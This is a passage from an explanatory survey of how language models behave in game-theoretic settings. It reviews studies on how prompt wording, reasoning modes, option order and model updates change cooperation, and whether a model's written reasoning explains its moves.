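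They also fixed one component of the 8B model's internal state at each of twenty values, and the probability of cooperation rose steadily across them from 0 to 92.5%. A player who can modify a model's internal state may therefore be able to produce action distributions that no prompt on their list produces, but a player who rents the model through a provider can usually only choose among the prompts.

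In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's results, Llama-3-70B has the highest final probability of cooperation but almost always defects after reasoning step by step. This contradicts their claim that the final probabilities rank the three models in the same order as their cooperation under step-by-step reasoning. They apply the logit lens before the model writes anything, so it may be measuring an initial leaning that the written reasoning then reverses. The probabilities fit the one-word answers better, since in those the 8B model defects and the other two cooperate.

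A prompt's effect also depends on the opponent. Whenever the 8B model played one of the larger models with one-word answers, both ended up defecting almost constantly, although the larger models always cooperated with one another. In a repeated game, a player therefore cannot learn what a prompt does from matches between copies of the same model.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

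Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o cooperated about 58% less when it had to reconsider its first decision, a drop similar to the one from step-by-step reasoning. They then compared ordinary models with counterparts designed to reason. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each contributed to the public good:

| Ordinary model | Contributions | Reasoning counterpart | Contributions |
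| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | The same, with extended thinking | 93 |

In a ten-round version, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma over reasoning styles, but o1's higher earnings within a mixed group do not show that a player would gain by switching to o1. The switch makes the other agents cooperate less, and Li and Shirado conclude that this can leave even the player who switches worse off.

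In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. The copies could join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens per round on average, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. But OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased: 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run. The agents in that run earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed, probably because they spent so much punishing one another.

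Most of these comparisons are between different models, and *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) cautions that these also differ in training data, size and safety training. The experiments that changed only the prompt are better evidence about the effect of a player's choice of prompt, but they used models from 2024.

Results from newer models suggest that reasoning does not have the same effect on every model. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without extended thinking and 26.5% with it. Affonso also found that a model's cooperation was easier to predict from the company that made it than from its reasoning ability. A prompt that asks for reasoning may also have little effect on models that already defect. In *GT-HarmBench*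 (2026), the vast majority of models defected when given 490 prisoner's dilemmas as payoffs alone.

### Rewording the same game

If a player writes all the text that its model reads, the model's sensitivity to wording gives the player more strategies. This sensitivity becomes a problem when a platform writes the rules, or when the player does not know which details matter.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt included a persona, a description of the character the agent should play, and the researchers wrote the same persona in three formats. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the plain version and 23.0% with the descriptive one, and its average payoff fell by 1.48 points per round. They also varied how the prompt framed the game and how it recorded past rounds.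 These are the largest differences in cooperation that each kind of change produced, in percentage points:

| Model | Persona format | Framing of the game | Record of past rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 75 | 19 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 9 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 9 | 1 |

With 30 runs per version, several of the smaller differences, including Gemini's 9 and 14, could be due to chance. The persona format matters most for three of the four models, which a player would have little reason to expect.

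Against four simple opponents, such as one that always defects, the same change of persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by only 27 points on average. Ye and colleagues conclude that interaction between language models amplified the effect. Part of the increase may have arisen because both agents' personas changed when two copies played each other, whereas only one changed against a simple opponent. A player who tests a prompt only against simple opponents may badly underestimate how much its wording matters.

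Changes to the description of the game can have equally large effects. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, Llama-3-8B cooperated 2% of the time when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma and 51% when it described a neutral task with the same payoffs. When they also doubled every payoff and added 1, which leaves the incentives unchanged, the model cooperated every time. The larger models still cooperated at least 91% of the time when the prompt omitted the sentence naming the equilibrium, but only 36% to 52% of the time when it called the actions "Circle" and "Square".

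*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for this kind of stability, which compares a model's action distributions under different descriptions of the same game. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no action in common. Using rates read off the charts of an earlier study, the paper compares a prisoner's dilemma set in a business meeting with one set in a conversation between friends. GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 trials in the business version and in 296 in the friends version, which gives a score of about 0.05. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.94 because it mostly defected in both. A high score is not evidence of skill, since a model that ignored the payoffs entirely would score 1.

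The order and labels of the options still affect newer models. When Nemotron answered at once in Foster's game, it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action was labelled Z than when it was labelled W. In *GT-HarmBench*, two players had to pick the same option without communicating. They succeeded 85% of the time when the options appeared in a fixed order, and shuffling the order lowered their success rate by 10.5 points on average. *MEMO* (2026) describes five versions of the rules of Kuhn poker, a very small form of poker, in styles ranging from a gladiator contest to a spy mission. Switching versions changed which model won some pairings and reordered the overall ranking.

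Reasoning can make a model less sensitive to details such as labels and order. Foster tested twelve combinations of the two. When the prizes favoured one action and the models reasoned first, the combination made almost no difference to what the three commercial models chose, or to what Gemma chose as the column player. Only 3 of 42 tests found a difference, about as many as chance would produce.

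Some apparent instability comes from faulty measurement. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* wrongly reported that models stopped bluffing when the researchers reworded the game. The software had failed to log the rounds in the reworded versions and counted the missing data as zeros. The corrected comparison has only ten games per version, too few to measure the size of any effect.

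### Averages that describe no actual prompt

A player can measure a prompt's effects carefully and still be wrong about them. In Foster's game with a large prize of twice the base, Gemma played top half the time overall as the row player, exactly as in equilibrium. But when it reasoned, it chose the action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the average came out at half. An opponent who knew the order of the options would have won every round. A player therefore needs to test the exact text it will send, including the order of the options.

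Opponents can run such tests too. When two separate copies of a model reasoned about the same prompt as the row player, they chose the same action at least 90% of the time, except for Gemini when the large prize was four times the base. In equilibrium, they would agree half the time. An opponent who correctly guesses the model and the prompt can therefore run its own copy and usually predict the move.

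### When the model changes

A measured distribution can also go out of date. Affonso found that GPT-4o mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 38.5% and GPT-5 mini 6.3%. Cooperation rose across Google's Flash models, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. There is no steady trend to extrapolate, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

Defection rises from about 50% with GPT-4o mini to 94% with GPT-5 mini, so it roughly doubles. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently", but 33 is the factor by which cooperation falls from GPT-4o mini to the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Because the comparison is between models with different names, it does not measure how much a provider changes a model that keeps its name. A player who can stay on a fixed version avoids such changes until the provider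 withdraws that version.

In the earlier matching-pennies example, A can lose if it doesn't notice that a prompt's effect has changed. In equilibrium, A uses A80 with probability 0.4 and A30 with probability 0.6, so its model shows heads half the time. Suppose an update makes the A30 prompt produce heads 60% of the time. If A keeps the same mixture, its model now shows heads with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68. A loses nothing on average as long as D also shows heads half the time. But if D notices the change and switches to D20, A loses an average of 0.216 per round. Even if A then changes its mixture, it loses at least 0.12 per round on average, as in the earlier version with a 60% prompt.

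### When wording matters more than strategy

If every exact text counts as a separate strategy, sensitivity to wording does not make the payoff table wrong. A paraphrase is another prompt that the table leaves out. But it may earn more than the original, so a player can sometimes break an equilibrium by rewording its own prompt.

Predictions about kinds of prompts, such as "players will choose cooperative prompts over aggressive ones", are less secure. Suppose cooperative prompts average 2.4 per round and aggressive ones 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across wordings of each kind. If payoffs are normally distributed across wordings, a randomly chosen aggressive prompt beats a randomly chosen cooperative one about 32% of the time. Running the same two prompts thousands of times would measure the difference between those two texts very precisely, but a player has to test many wordings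 to learn which kind is better. With 20 wordings of each kind and enough plays of each wording, the standard error of the difference between the two kinds falls to just under 0.1.

In experiments, changing a prompt's wording can affect payoffs as much as changing the strategy it describes. In Willis and colleagues' payoffs, a cooperative player earns 0.91 points more per round against a cooperator than an aggressive player does. Reformatting the personas in Ye and colleagues' experiment changed GPT-5.2's payoff by 1.48 points, in a prisoner's dilemma with the same rewards for cooperation and defection as Willis and colleagues' game. The figures are not directly comparable because the experiments used different models and methods, but a payoff table built from one wording of each prompt could easily rank the strategies wrongly.

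### Does the written reasoning explain the move?

A player can measure a prompt's effect by comparing the model's moves under different prompts, without knowing why the model made them. The equilibrium conditions require only this measurement. But people often improve prompts by reading the model's reasoning to see what went wrong, and this works only if the reasoning reflects what caused the move.

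Gemma's habit of choosing the first option is a counterexample. When it was the row player in games with a base prize of $100 and a large prize of twice that, the order of the options predicted its move perfectly, yet its reasoning mentioned joint or total earnings in 85% of replies. Joint earnings were $300 in every outcome, so they could not have favoured either action. Foster counted the mentions with a keyword search, so Gemma may not have given joint earnings as its reason every time.

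A correct calculation may not determine the move either. Foster read 20 replies from Haiku as the column player, chosen so that half ended in left and half in right. Haiku calculated a mixed equilibrium in all 20, correctly in most. In the replies that ended in right, it picked the action with the higher equilibrium probability, while in those that ended in left, it used joint earnings as a tie-breaker.

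Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that agents whose groups became more cooperative gave cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than agents whose groups drifted towards defection. The arguments may have led to the contributions, but the same pattern would appear if the models wrote arguments to justify choices they were already likely to make.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). They trained probes, which are simple statistical tools, to estimate hidden facts about a game from a model's internal state just before it moved. These facts included the opponent's strategy in a repeated game and the opponent's card in a poker game. In four of five tasks, the probes' estimates were more accurate than the models' answers to direct questions. A model's stated view of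 its opponent can therefore leave out information that it has already extracted from the game.

The models also made poor use of that information. In about 95% of games, they would have earned more by responding optimally to the probes' estimates. Writing the estimates into the prompt did not consistently raise their payoffs. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose a move. Sobotka and colleagues found that changing the internal estimates only weakly affected the models' actions.

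To check a suspected cause of a model's move, a player can change one line of the prompt at a time and run the game again, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos did with the names of the actions. This is a better test than reading the model's explanation, and it does not require access to the model's internal state.
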